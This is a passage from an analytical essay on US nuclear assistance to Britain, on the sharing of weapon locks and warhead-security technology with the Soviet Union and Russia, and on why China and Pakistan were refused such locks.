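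Britain still needed a modern way to deliver its bombs. It chose Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, but the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled it in late 1962. Freedman (2025) writes in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that the cancellation looked like an effort to push Britain out of the nuclear business. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and obtained Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines. In return, he committed the British force to the defence of the Western alliance, except where his government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Freedman remarks that it is hard to think of a case for nuclear use in which they would not be, so the exception gave Britain all the freedom it needed.

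The UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) turned the Nassau deal into a contract. The United States would sell the missiles, along with launching, fire-control and navigation equipment, spare parts and training, while Britain would provide the submarines and warheads. American factories would build the British missiles on the same production lines as the US Navy's, to the same standard and at the same prices, plus 5% towards research and development. Britain could not let any other country see or use the equipment without American consent. The text contains no expiry date.

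In a 1987 memorandum, now available in Nonproarchive's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), a British defence official considered how easily the United States could withdraw its support. He thought the American obligations under the sales agreement were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect. But either party could end the 1958 agreement with one year's notice, and nothing guaranteed that it would survive if an American administration decided that it harmed US interests. Britain also had little to bargain with in nuclear matters. It had recently lent the Americans some tritium, a gas used in warheads, but only a very small part of what they needed.

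Until 2024, the part of the 1958 agreement covering transfers of nuclear materials and equipment had an expiry date, which the two governments extended every five or ten years. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (IPFM, 2024) reports that on 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment removing the date. The amendment took effect on 14 November, according to the defence minister Pollard in *USA* (2025). In *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (International Agreements Committee, 2024), the defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid told members of the House of Lords that much of the amendment was housekeeping, but he withdrew the word after they pointed out that Parliament would lose its regular chance to examine the treaty. In the House of Commons, 27 members signed a motion, *Mutual Defence Agreement* (UK Parliament, 2024), noting that the change removed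 the regular opportunity for amendment and expiry.

The amendment makes the supply somewhat safer, since a hostile president can no longer end the transfers by letting a deadline pass. However, the two governments also confirmed that they would settle any disagreement by consultation, without going to a court or arbitrator. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says the treaty is difficult to terminate but warns that Washington could ignore it, or threaten to do so as leverage.

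### What Britain buys, borrows and builds

Britain now uses Trident II, the successor to Polaris. The table combines details from Chatham House, the Ministry of Defence and the disarmament campaign CND (2026).

| Part of the force | What the United States provides | What Britain provides |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Manufacture, storage and periodic overhaul by Lockheed Martin | Payment, and a contribution to development costs |
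| Warheads | Aeroshells (the outer casings that survive re-entry) and other non-nuclear parts | Design and manufacture, mainly at Aldermaston |
| Submarines | Fire-control and navigation systems, some reactor technology, a shared missile compartment design | Construction at Barrow-in-Furness, reactors, crews |
| Bases and testing | Missile handling in Georgia and a test range off Florida | The home port at Faslane in Scotland |
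| The order to fire | Nothing | The prime minister's decision and British communications |

Britain builds its own warheads, but *Armas nucleares del Reino Unido 2024* (2024), a survey of the British arsenal, describes their designs as closely tied to American ones. The next British warhead, Astraea, will share its re-entry body with a new American warhead, the W93.

Writers disagree about who owns the missiles. CND says that Britain leases them, while the survey says that Britain owns missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. The survey's description better fits the sales agreement, which refers to a purchase. But the location of the missiles matters more here than their ownership. British submarines collect them from the American base at King's Bay, Georgia, and return them there for overhaul, and Reaction reports that Britain has no stockpile of its own beyond its deployed missiles.

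The arrangement saves Britain money, though nobody has published a reliable figure for the savings. When a member of the Lords committee asked Pitt-Rashid whether the United States on balance subsidised the British deterrent, he agreed that this was "the net effect". Chatham House puts Trident's share of the British defence budget at about 6% in 2023.

### Getting past Moscow's defences

Britain's most difficult technical problem was hitting its main target, Moscow, which the Soviet Union had surrounded with interceptor missiles. British planners thought that a small force would deter only if it could destroy the Soviet capital without American support. Historians call this the Moscow Criterion. Sonnenfeldt (1971) told Kissinger in *NSSM 123* that Britain had asked for help upgrading Polaris to get through Moscow's defenses. The British called the project Super Antelope, and later Chevaline.

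Most American agencies favoured helping Britain, according to a summary Kissinger prepared for Nixon. The arms control agency wanted no commitment to later stages while talks with Moscow were under way, and the CIA warned of trouble with France. Nixon approved help only for the two-year phase in which British engineers would define the project. In the resulting order, Kissinger reserved decisions on later assistance, the use of American missile ranges and whether British staff could attend American nuclear tests. He also wanted the British told that success was not guaranteed. Washington later authorised up to three British tests in Nevada, all without publicity.

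In August 1972 the Americans proposed several upgrades to the British. Scowcroft (1973) sent Kissinger the costs in *British SLBM Upgrade*. Support for Super Antelope would require another $100 million of research. Poseidon missiles without MIRVs (independently aimed warheads) could cost as much as $700 million, and an early version of Trident about $600 million.

The choice depended on whether to exhaust the defence by sending more real warheads than it could stop or to deceive it with decoys. With four warheads on each of its 16 missiles, a British submarine would present 64 real targets, as many as there were interceptors around Moscow at the time, so every interceptor that missed would let a warhead through.

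Chevaline carried only two warheads per missile, or 32 per submarine. Suppose that each missile also released ten convincing decoys, and that each of the 64 interceptors destroyed one object chosen at random. The defenders would face 192 objects and would on average destroy

64 × 32/192 ≈ 11 warheads,

which leaves 21. If their radar could tell warheads from decoys, they could fire two interceptors at each warhead and perhaps stop them all. The paper that Scowcroft forwarded raised exactly this danger. Light decoys slow down sharply when they reach the air, so a defender who waits until then can pick out the warheads. The Americans thought the Soviet Union might deploy interceptors able to do this before Super Antelope was ready.

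Britain chose Super Antelope anyway. Prime Minister Edward Heath told Nixon that the Poseidon option was too expensive, according to Burr's (2021) collection of declassified papers, *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*. British officials also wanted to preserve Britain's ability to develop delivery systems. They had sounded out Washington about a Poseidon with MIRVs, but Kissinger did not want Britain to get so far ahead of France and expected trouble with Congress and Moscow.

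Britain made a political concession in return for the help. The Pentagon wanted larger facilities on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean whose inhabitants Britain had recently expelled. On 16 January 1974 the British ambassador told the White House that his government had agreed. Nixon approved further cooperation on Super Antelope the next day. Scowcroft noticed that the British themselves were linking the two subjects, as Defense Secretary Schlesinger had wanted to do.

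Chevaline was late and expensive. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol in 1982, although the Americans had expected the refit in about 1976 or 1977. The government concealed the programme from the public and most of the cabinet until January 1980, when Defence Secretary Francis Pym told Parliament that it would cost about £1 billion. *Britain develops unstoppable Polaris nuclear missile*, a press report from that year on Papers Past, states that officials hid the cost in successive defence budgets.

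Besides the upgrade, the effort brought Britain more American nuclear cooperation. The 1987 memorandum records that American scientists withdrew all but basic support when Britain stopped nuclear testing for several years, then restored and extended the exchanges after testing resumed. The official wrote that Britain's success in finishing the Chevaline warhead alone helped to "unlock" the nuclear aspects of Trident. As with negative guidance to France, a state with little expertise of its own would gain less from such exchanges and be less likely to be offered them.

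### The terms for Trident

Prime Minister James Callaghan asked President Carter in January 1979 about Trident I, a missile that could carry up to eight MIRVs. Carter was receptive, but he made the British wait because he wanted to protect an arms treaty with Moscow and a NATO decision on missiles in Europe. His national security adviser suggested asking Margaret Thatcher, by then prime minister, to wait until 1981. The two governments announced the sale in July 1980. American law would have required Britain to pay about $400 million towards the missile's development, but Carter's officials settled for $100 million, and Britain agreed to man Rapier air-defence missiles around American bases on its territory. Burr's documents show that wider American access to Diego Garcia was a secret part of the deal.

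The deal was out of date within about a year, because the United States decided to build the larger Trident II and retire Trident I. Britain would have had to support the older missile alone if it had kept it, and Thatcher chose the new one. Weinberger (1982), Reagan's defense secretary, and his British counterpart, John Nott, exchanged letters setting Britain's contribution to development at $116 million. American negotiators had first asked for $222 million, and officials had put the full charge at $700 million to $900 million. In return for the discount, Britain would operate the Rapier batteries and spend its remaining savings on conventional forces. The two governments then brought Trident II under the Polaris Sales Agreement on 19 October 1982 (UK Government, *Exchange of Notes*, 1983).

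Trident II can land within about 90 metres of its target, according to Burr. That is accurate enough for counterforce, which Ford's officials had tried to keep out of their help to France. Britain had asked for the missile to threaten Moscow and other cities, and did not need the extra range. It got the accuracy and the range because it had to buy whatever the US Navy was buying. A helper that sells standard equipment from its own production line would find it hard to supply only second-strike capability.

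### Who can fire, and for how long

British ministers and their critics often fail to address each other's arguments because they mean different things by "independence". Operational independence concerns who can order and carry out a launch, while supply independence concerns how long the force would last if American support ended.

The official case that Britain can fire its missiles independently is strong. In the UK Defence Journal's *UK government affirms independence of nuclear deterrent*, the defence minister Lord Coaker calls the force "completely operationally independent" and adds that only the prime minister can authorise firing, even as part of a NATO response. Reaction reports that successive prime ministers have insisted that firing does not require American permission, codes or satellites. The missile steers by gyroscopes and star sightings, so it does not depend on the American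 GPS network.

British Trident warheads reportedly have no coded lock, or PAL. Instead, officers on board must authenticate the prime minister's order, and several members of the crew must act together to launch a missile. If an attack has destroyed the government, the captain opens a letter that the prime minister wrote in advance and that is kept in the submarine's safe. Such arrangements go back decades. A 1983 Cabinet Office report, which Burr published, covers "Last Resort" procedures for use if the prime minister and her deputies were out of action.

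Retaliation is more certain without a lock, because a submarine that has lost contact with London does not need a code to launch. A supplier also has one fewer place to hide a means of disabling the weapon. The drawback is that preventing an unauthorised launch depends on the crew's discipline. Britain can accept this more easily than most states, since it has few submarines, selects their crews carefully and keeps them far from anyone who might try to seize a weapon.

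Britain is much less independent in supply. Freedman expects Britain to face difficulties about six months after a break with the United States, as submarines end their patrols and enter long refits. Others expect a slower decline. An analyst quoted in The Times' *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025) thought Britain would still have plenty of missiles, but that the cost of eventually replacing them would be "excruciating".

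A rough calculation shows why the missiles might outlast the first difficulties. Suppose Britain holds N missiles, each needs an overhaul every T years, and their due dates are evenly spread. If overhauls stop, the number still within their service period after t years is

N × (1 − t/T).

With 24 missiles (N), enough to put eight on each of three submarines, and an overhaul every six years (T), eight missiles would remain after four years, enough for one submarine. These values of N and T are only illustrative. Engineers could probably extend the limit, since a missile does not fail on the day its overhaul falls due. But problems with spare parts or software support, or a fault that only the manufacturer understands, could cause trouble much sooner.

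Both sides of the British argument can therefore be right. Washington could not stop a British launch during a crisis lasting days or weeks, but in a quarrel lasting years it could make the force unusable. Dombey, in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, objects to politicians who speak of an "independent nuclear deterrent" while renting its missiles. The rental matters a great deal to a British government deciding whether to defy an American president, but hardly at all to an enemy deciding whether to attack Britain this month.

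### Doubts since 2025

Thatcher's cabinet bought Trident missiles from the United States partly to protect Britain in case the Americans deserted it. According to its records for March 1982, the cabinet considered a force under national control essential because nobody could foresee the American attitude to Europe's defence over the next 30 to 40 years. The missiles would still protect Britain if a president stayed out of a war, since they are already at sea, but Britain would lose that protection if he also stopped servicing them.

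This second possibility became a political issue after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Chatham House advised Britain to stay close to Washington for now while exploring substitutes with European allies, though it expected a British missile to be slow and expensive to develop. French missiles might be quicker if engineers could fit them into British submarines. But Britain would then depend on France, and a future French government might be no friendlier than the American one.

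The Liberal Democrats, a British opposition party, want to go further. In *Britain must end its dangerous dependence on Trump’s America for nuclear deterrent* (2026), their leader Ed Davey calls for Britain to learn to maintain its existing missiles at home, then build its own replacement for the 2040s. Prime Minister Keir Starmer replied in Parliament that Davey had no idea what his plan would cost or how it would work. Davey's first step looks more feasible than his second, because the 1963 agreement already gave Britain access to technical documents for making parts to maintain and repair the missiles. Britain would still need trained staff and a factory.

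Former American officials disagree about how much has changed. Franklin Miller, who worked on nuclear policy in government for many years, told the Lords that there is hand-wringing whenever a new president arrives but that common interests prevail (International Relations and Defence Committee, *The UK’s future relationship with the US*, 2025). He also thought the British force helped the United States, because a Russian leader might gamble that one of the two countries would not respond to an attack but could never count on both holding back. Lauren Speranza, formerly of the Pentagon, found the American approach to NATO more transactional and somewhat less reliable, and doubted that one election could repair the lost trust. The past crises Miller cited are reassuring, but they all occurred under presidents who still valued the alliance.

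British policy has since increased this dependence in one respect. In 2025 the government announced that it would buy at least 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. Guo Xiaobing (郭晓兵, 2026), in *英国持续推进核力量建设*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, points out that the bombs remain American property and that Britain would need the president's approval to use them. The aircraft will therefore have less operational independence than Trident. Guo also argues that a serious split between London and Washington would expose the weakness of the submarine force, so rival governments are evidently as aware of Britain's dependence as British critics are.

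### Depending on a helper one fears

Britain has accepted these terms because it does not expect to fight the United States. A state that wanted protection from American counterforce would be relying on the country it needed to deter, which would build its missiles, know their exact performance and decide when they could be overhauled. An American government planning a disarming strike could first withhold parts for a few years and use the missiles' design data to improve its interceptors. The recipient's generals would have to assume such a plan existed even if it did not.

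Neither money nor a better contract would solve this. Britain has had a treaty with no expiry date, shared production lines and decades of trust between engineers, yet its officials concluded in 1987 that nothing guaranteed continued support. A rival would start with none of that trust. It would also have little reason to believe that an American supplier had not hidden a weakness in the equipment, and it is extremely difficult to prove that a complete missile has none.

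Some parts of the British arrangement could still suit a state that is wary of its helper. Advice on testing a warhead's resistance to radiation, or time at a test site, gives the recipient knowledge that the helper cannot take back. The recipient can check the advice with its own experiments and build the resulting parts at home. Chevaline came closest to this kind of help, because British engineers designed the system and could have kept using what they learned after a break with the United States. But they still relied on the Nevada test site and on Lockheed to fit their work to an American missile. A state that feared its helper would have to develop those facilities itself or find them in a country it trusted more, and it would pay far more than Britain did for an equally good force.

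## Sharing weapon locks and warhead security with Moscow

American nuclear bombs stored in Europe have coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), that stop anyone from arming them without the code. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to copy these locks. Thirty years later, American and Russian engineers worked together on guarding Russia's warheads. Both efforts were meant to prevent theft, accidents and unauthorised use. They did little to help Russian weapons survive an attack, but they are the clearest examples of the United States helping its main nuclear rival with its arsenal.

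### From combination locks to weapons that disable themselves

In 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the locks. (Foster later ran the missile talks with France.) Committee members then inspected NATO bases in Europe, where American control over American weapons was sometimes very weak. At one airfield, an allied pilot sat ready to take off in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs. The only American in sight was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When Agnew asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

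President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allies until his officials had a plan for fitting locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

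The earliest devices were combination locks with three or four digits. Some blocked a space that had to hold a firing component, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Electromechanical switches came next. Crews entered the code through a portable box that plugged into the weapon or, in later versions, from the cockpit.

A short code gives little protection against a thief who has time. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, and someone trying one every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. Designers therefore lengthened the codes and limited the number of attempts. Six digits allow a million combinations, so if the weapon disables itself after, say, ten wrong entries, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000.

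Someone could also try to bypass the code by wiring around the lock, which was fairly easy when the lock was simply attached to the weapon's circuits. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California began looking for a way to make tampering ruin the weapon, rather than trying to build an unbreakable lock. By 1964 they had shown that this would work. Designers buried later PALs deep inside the weapon, and surrounded some with a skin that, if pierced, disables the weapon so that only the factory can repair it.

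The armed forces fitted the locks slowly. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many American battlefield weapons in the region had no PAL. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

### Always and never

Officers had a serious reason to be wary. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) explains that nuclear weapons should always launch when leaders order it and never without proper authorisation, but that measures that serve one aim often hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. His colleague Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought that American commanders had been asked to do the impossible, because politicians wanted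 them ready to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice and also wanted no mistakes. A former launch officer has said that the Air Force for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would never delay anyone, though the Air Force denies this.

A lock doesn't protect a weapon from attack, so it doesn't change d, the chance that an attack destroys each weapon. It can even make retaliation less likely. In the earlier example, quieter submarines raised the chance that at least one would survive to 99%. If the survivors need a code from the capital, and the code has an 80% chance of getting through after an attack, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. The US Navy, like the British one, long relied on its crews' procedures instead of PALs, and only later added a coded control to the launch system.

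Land-based weapons are different, because dispersal protects them but, as Wohlstetter warned, raises the risk of accidents. American commanders came to accept PALs when they saw that locks would let them disperse weapons in a crisis without giving up control, so locks can indirectly help a force survive.

PALs offer the least protection once a war has begun. They guard mainly against use before a president has given permission, as War on the Rocks points out, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. Arceneaux warns that states which hand authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endanger stability. A government that gives out the unlocking codes early is handing over that authority, however good its locks are.

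### How Washington passed the idea to Moscow

American newspapers and magazines began describing the locks in 1961. Kennedy needed extra money from Congress to pay for the programme, so it could hardly have stayed secret. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke about the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. The administration hoped that Soviet officials would take note. In 1963 American participants discussed the idea with Soviet scientists at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences on nuclear dangers for scientists from both blocs.

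The political scientist Jeffrey Ding treats these disclosures as a successful transfer of technology between enemies (*Keep your enemies safer*, 2024). The Americans handed over no hardware, circuit diagrams or codes, and they learned nothing about Soviet warheads. Soviet engineers already knew how their own weapons worked, so once they had the principle that a weapon stays inert until someone enters a code, they could decide for themselves where to put the lock. Moscow also had no reason to fear a hidden American switch in a device that its own engineers had designed and built.

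Western specialists concluded by the early 1990s that coded locks blocked the launch of Soviet strategic missiles and that the General Staff in Moscow controlled the codes. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had missiles on its territory that it could not fire without codes from Moscow.

It is much harder to show that the American disclosures were the cause. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers and for years kept many warheads in separate storage under special guard. They might well have invented a coded lock without prompting, since the principle is simple. But they probably learned from the disclosures that the United States thought the locks worked and was paying to install them on its own weapons, which would have made it easier for a Soviet engineer to argue for the expense.

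Critics could object that safer weapons would let Moscow keep its forces on higher alert. A government worried about theft or mutiny can store its warheads away from its missiles, so that a launch takes hours to prepare. If locks remove that worry, it can mount the warheads and keep the missiles ready to fire.

To judge the objection, suppose that a state keeps 50 weapons on alert and that locks cut each weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use to a tenth of its old level. The total risk of unauthorised use would exceed its old level only if the state put more than 500 weapons on alert. By this measure, the locks benefit everybody. However, they do not prevent leaders from ordering a launch after a false alarm, and this danger grows as more missiles are ready to launch within minutes.

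From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union kept more missiles ready to launch. It would probably have done so even without locks, because by then it had fuels that could stay in a missile for years and reason to fear an American strike on its silos. A force that is ready to launch is also harder to destroy before launch. An American who wanted Moscow to feel secure could count that as a benefit, while one who planned to destroy Soviet missiles first would count it as a loss.

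### Blankets, railcars and containers

After 1991 the main danger was that Russia would lose control of its weapons. It had to bring back thousands of warheads from other former Soviet republics, mostly by rail, while its economy was collapsing. Congress responded with a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which paid for the safe transport, storage and dismantling of Soviet weapons. The United States supplied armoured blankets to shield warhead containers from bullets and fragments, improvements for railcars, and tools for emergency teams, none of which required either side to reveal how a warhead worked.

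The scientists soon wanted to go further. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collected the memories of 22 American and Russian participants. Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, one of Russia's two warhead design institutes, recalled that after the Chernobyl disaster Russian specialists no longer wanted to rely on rules and discipline alone, but also wanted technical safeguards to reduce the effect of human error. He thought the Americans were ahead in these. Moscow had evidently not caught up in weapon safety as a whole, whatever it had learned from the disclosures of the 1960s.

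Ilkaev first worked with the Americans on an accident-resistant container for pits, the fissile cores of warheads. During a visit to New Mexico in December 1992, his colleagues asked to talk privately about dismantling warheads safely. Washington did not answer the proposal for months. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, started cooperating anyway, using $1 million of its own weapons budget. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in all, and had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

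The two sides already had some practice in working together without revealing secrets. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its underground nuclear tests. The Soviet side feared that the measuring cables would also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb, and at first could not explain the problem without giving away the secret. Engineers solved it by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Evgeny Avrorin, who led the other Russian design institute's delegation in 1993, told Hecker that trust was the most important result of these tests.

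### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, known as WSSX, in December 1994, and it took effect the following June. It set up three working groups: one on safety during dismantling, one on protecting warheads in storage and transport, and one on accidents and the handling of sensitive information. The laboratories held at least eight workshops in the first five years.

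Dismantling was so sensitive that they did not hold a formal workshop on it until June 2000. There the Livermore scientists described a solvent that removes explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead. A Russian specialist said that the United States "has given us a gift". American officials had tried to ration much the same kind of practical knowledge in their dealings with France, yet they gave this to a former enemy whose missiles could still reach American cities.

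The most ambitious project concerned the containers in which Russia stores and moves its warheads. Russian weapon institutes and companies had developed AMIS, a system that monitors the condition of a warhead inside its container, while Sandia was developing a similar one called T-1. Each side sent its system to the other for testing, which showed that both worked and did much the same job. In a follow-on project, TOBOS (from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems"), the engineers adapted AMIS for storage sites, trucks and trains. They tested it at a Russian defence ministry centre in the north of Saint Petersburg. The ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which guards Russia's warheads, and its American counterpart in the Pentagon both took part.

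Russia therefore ended up with its own equipment, improved with American money and advice. Sandia, the American laboratory, presented the equipment as Russian. Its records include *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004) and, from the Russian institute VNIIA, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005). Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA says in Hecker's roundtable that the defence ministry later introduced some of the tested technologies at its facilities, though he doesn't say how many.

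Ownership mattered because a monitoring network records where warheads are and what condition they are in. Guards need this information, but an enemy could also use it to plan a counterforce attack. If Russia had installed American sensors and software, it would have had to trust that no data were leaking to the Pentagon. AMIS required much less trust because Russia knew what was inside it and controlled the data. The Americans did gain some knowledge from WSSX and related work. Afanasiev's *Summary of RFNC-VNIIEF Joint Nuclear Safety Projects* mentions a history of Soviet nuclear weapons and a book on the safety of Russian ones, both written under contract for the US Department of Defense.

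### How the exchange came apart

Several Americans who took part in WSSX blame its decline on its own success. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added warhead dismantling to it, in deliberately ambiguous wording. Funding followed, and the laboratories began work on "transparency", or ways for each country to check that the other is destroying warheads. They developed many methods, but neither government has ever used them.

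This changed the nature of the work for the Russian authorities, because inspection methods could reveal information to the other side in a way that advice on preventing fires did not. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons analyst, recalls that the authorities refused joint computer modelling of dismantling, and that in 2003 politicians told the institutes not to sign new contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005. Washington then proposed new documents on intellectual property and legal liability, which lawyers were still discussing years later. The American laboratories had closed the last projects by 2009, though Ding dates the exchange from 1994 to 2007.

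Russian officials believed that the US energy secretary had earlier offered them fast computers, which would help them maintain warheads without nuclear tests. The State and Commerce Departments blocked the export, and the Russians resented it for years. The refusal was understandable, since the computers would also have helped Russia design new warheads, but it meant that WSSX helped Russia guard its weapons much more than it helped Russia keep them working.

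### Ding's explanation

The United States kept its weapon locks from China and Pakistan, although sharing safety technology could reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, which threaten everybody. The usual explanations are political. A country may fear that sharing the technology would give away secrets, encourage the spread of nuclear weapons or anger its own legislature.

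Ding thinks that the complexity of the technology also matters. A newspaper article can carry a simple idea across a border, but a complex system depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. To adapt such a system to another country's warheads, the helper's engineers need to know something about those warheads, and the recipient's engineers need to ask questions that may reveal their weak points. Neither group will do this with strangers, so help with complex systems requires years of contact, through which each side learns what it can safely discuss.

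He tests the argument on the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after 1991, China and Pakistan, with support from 20 interviews. The American and Russian recollections of WSSX fit his argument well. The engineers moved from test measurements to pit containers, then to small workshops, and only then to warheads and TOBOS. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, likewise describe the cooperation as much about people as about warheads and fissile material.

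Yet with only four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of contact from that of politics. The United States was the helper in all four, so American law and fears may explain more than Ding's theory allows. Russia is also his only example of a complex transfer that succeeded, and it was unusually weak at the time. Yuri Barmakov, VNIIA's director, admits in Hecker's roundtable that his institute began out of "curiosity and materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were then a great help. Sandia spent at least 80% of its cooperation money in Russia. Voznyuk insists that money was not the main reason, and the contacts did survive Russia's financial crash of 1998. But they faded in the early 2000s as Russian finances recovered, as one would expect if poverty had sustained them.

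Cause and effect could also run the other way, since engineers can meet for years only if their governments issue visas, approve subjects and pay for flights. Sandia started before there was a formal agreement, but it still needed the State Department's approval. By 2005 the two groups of engineers had more experience with each other than ever, and the exchange ended anyway. Contact may be necessary for complex help, but it wasn't enough to keep the help going.

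The French programme, which is not among Ding's cases, suggests that even wide contact is not always necessary. American advice helped France repair its missiles although the talks ran through a single channel on each side. But France was an ally, and the problems were familiar.

In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) studies three attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow in the 1950s and 1960s, including the pause in testing that collapsed in 1961. He argues, without giving engineers a special role, that cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. Weapon locks meet the first condition because they add nothing to a missile's range or accuracy, and there is little to cheat on when one side just publishes an idea. His account also helps to explain why Washington refused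 the fast computers. Ding's theory is more useful for explaining why the idea of a lock could be shared through the press while a container monitor took a decade of meetings. Politics seems to decide whether a rival may help at all, and the complexity of the technology then determines how long the help takes and how much each side must reveal.

### Technical contact in 2026

No successor to WSSX is publicly known. Russia ended most joint work on securing its nuclear materials at the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and in 2016 suspended a newer agreement on nuclear research. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2023). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign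 group, notes.

In 2023, McDonnell called the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim." In September 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center found that relations among the major nuclear powers were growing more hostile. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* still recommends practical nuclear cooperation as a way to avoid an arms race among the United States, Russia and China.

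American officials could still publish a useful safety idea for Moscow to copy, as they did in the 1960s, but building another TOBOS would be far harder. Many of the people who built the first one began meeting in the early 1990s, and their successors have had few chances to get to know each other. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on WSSX at VNIIEF, says it proved sensitive cooperation possible "in the absence of political friendship", but the two governments were then at least willing to let their weapons engineers talk.

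## Why China and Pakistan did not receive American weapon locks

The United States encouraged the Soviet Union to copy its weapon locks, called permissive action links (PALs), but refused when China asked for help with them about twenty years later. After 2001 it also decided not to share them with Pakistan, although it spent almost $100 million on other ways of protecting Pakistan's weapons. Officials gave legal reasons both times, but these were weak in China's case and debatable in Pakistan's. Politics and mutual suspicion mattered at least as much.

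### China's requests

Harold Agnew, one of the two scientists Congress asked to look into the locks in 1960, later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, a Chinese physicist named K.C. Wang asked him about his interests. Agnew answered "defense science", unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. An invitation followed, and in the early 1980s Agnew, by then in private industry, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with PALs. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that officials at the Department of Energy replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it, an answer Agnew thought very short-sighted.

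The security of China's weapons became a more pressing question in 1989, when the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration nevertheless decided not to share the locks. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes a New York Times report that officials feared teaching China too much about American weaponry. Chinese weapons scientists were still interested, and in 1994 they approached Los Alamos about working together on weapon safety and security.

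Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe, meaning that a fire or crash that set off the explosive at one point might cause a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. American visitors learned that China left protection to "politically reliable" guards and did not regard terrorism as a threat, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. A PAL would have protected Beijing if the guards proved less reliable than it thought, but it would not have made the warheads safer in a fire.

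Hecker's group suspected that Russia might already have helped China with PALs by 1994. If it had, the American refusal cost China little.

### The laboratory exchanges

Danny Stillman, a weapons scientist and intelligence analyst at Los Alamos, made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999. Coll (2001) reported in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* that Stillman visited nearly all of China's secret weapons facilities and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists. The Chinese let in the five Americans on the 1990 visit even though they knew that three of them, including Stillman, worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker thinks his hosts wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and did research, and cared less about particular secrets.

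According to Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, a formal programme began with a State Department request in July 1994. That October Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. He recommended cooperation on basic science, converting military work to civilian use, controlling nuclear materials, and weapon safety. His hosts had shown particular interest in weapon safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

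The two sides held five major workshops in the first two years. For a week in June 1998, they showed officials in Beijing how to combine equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material into one system. China therefore received help protecting plutonium and uranium from theft, but none with weapon locks or safer warhead design.

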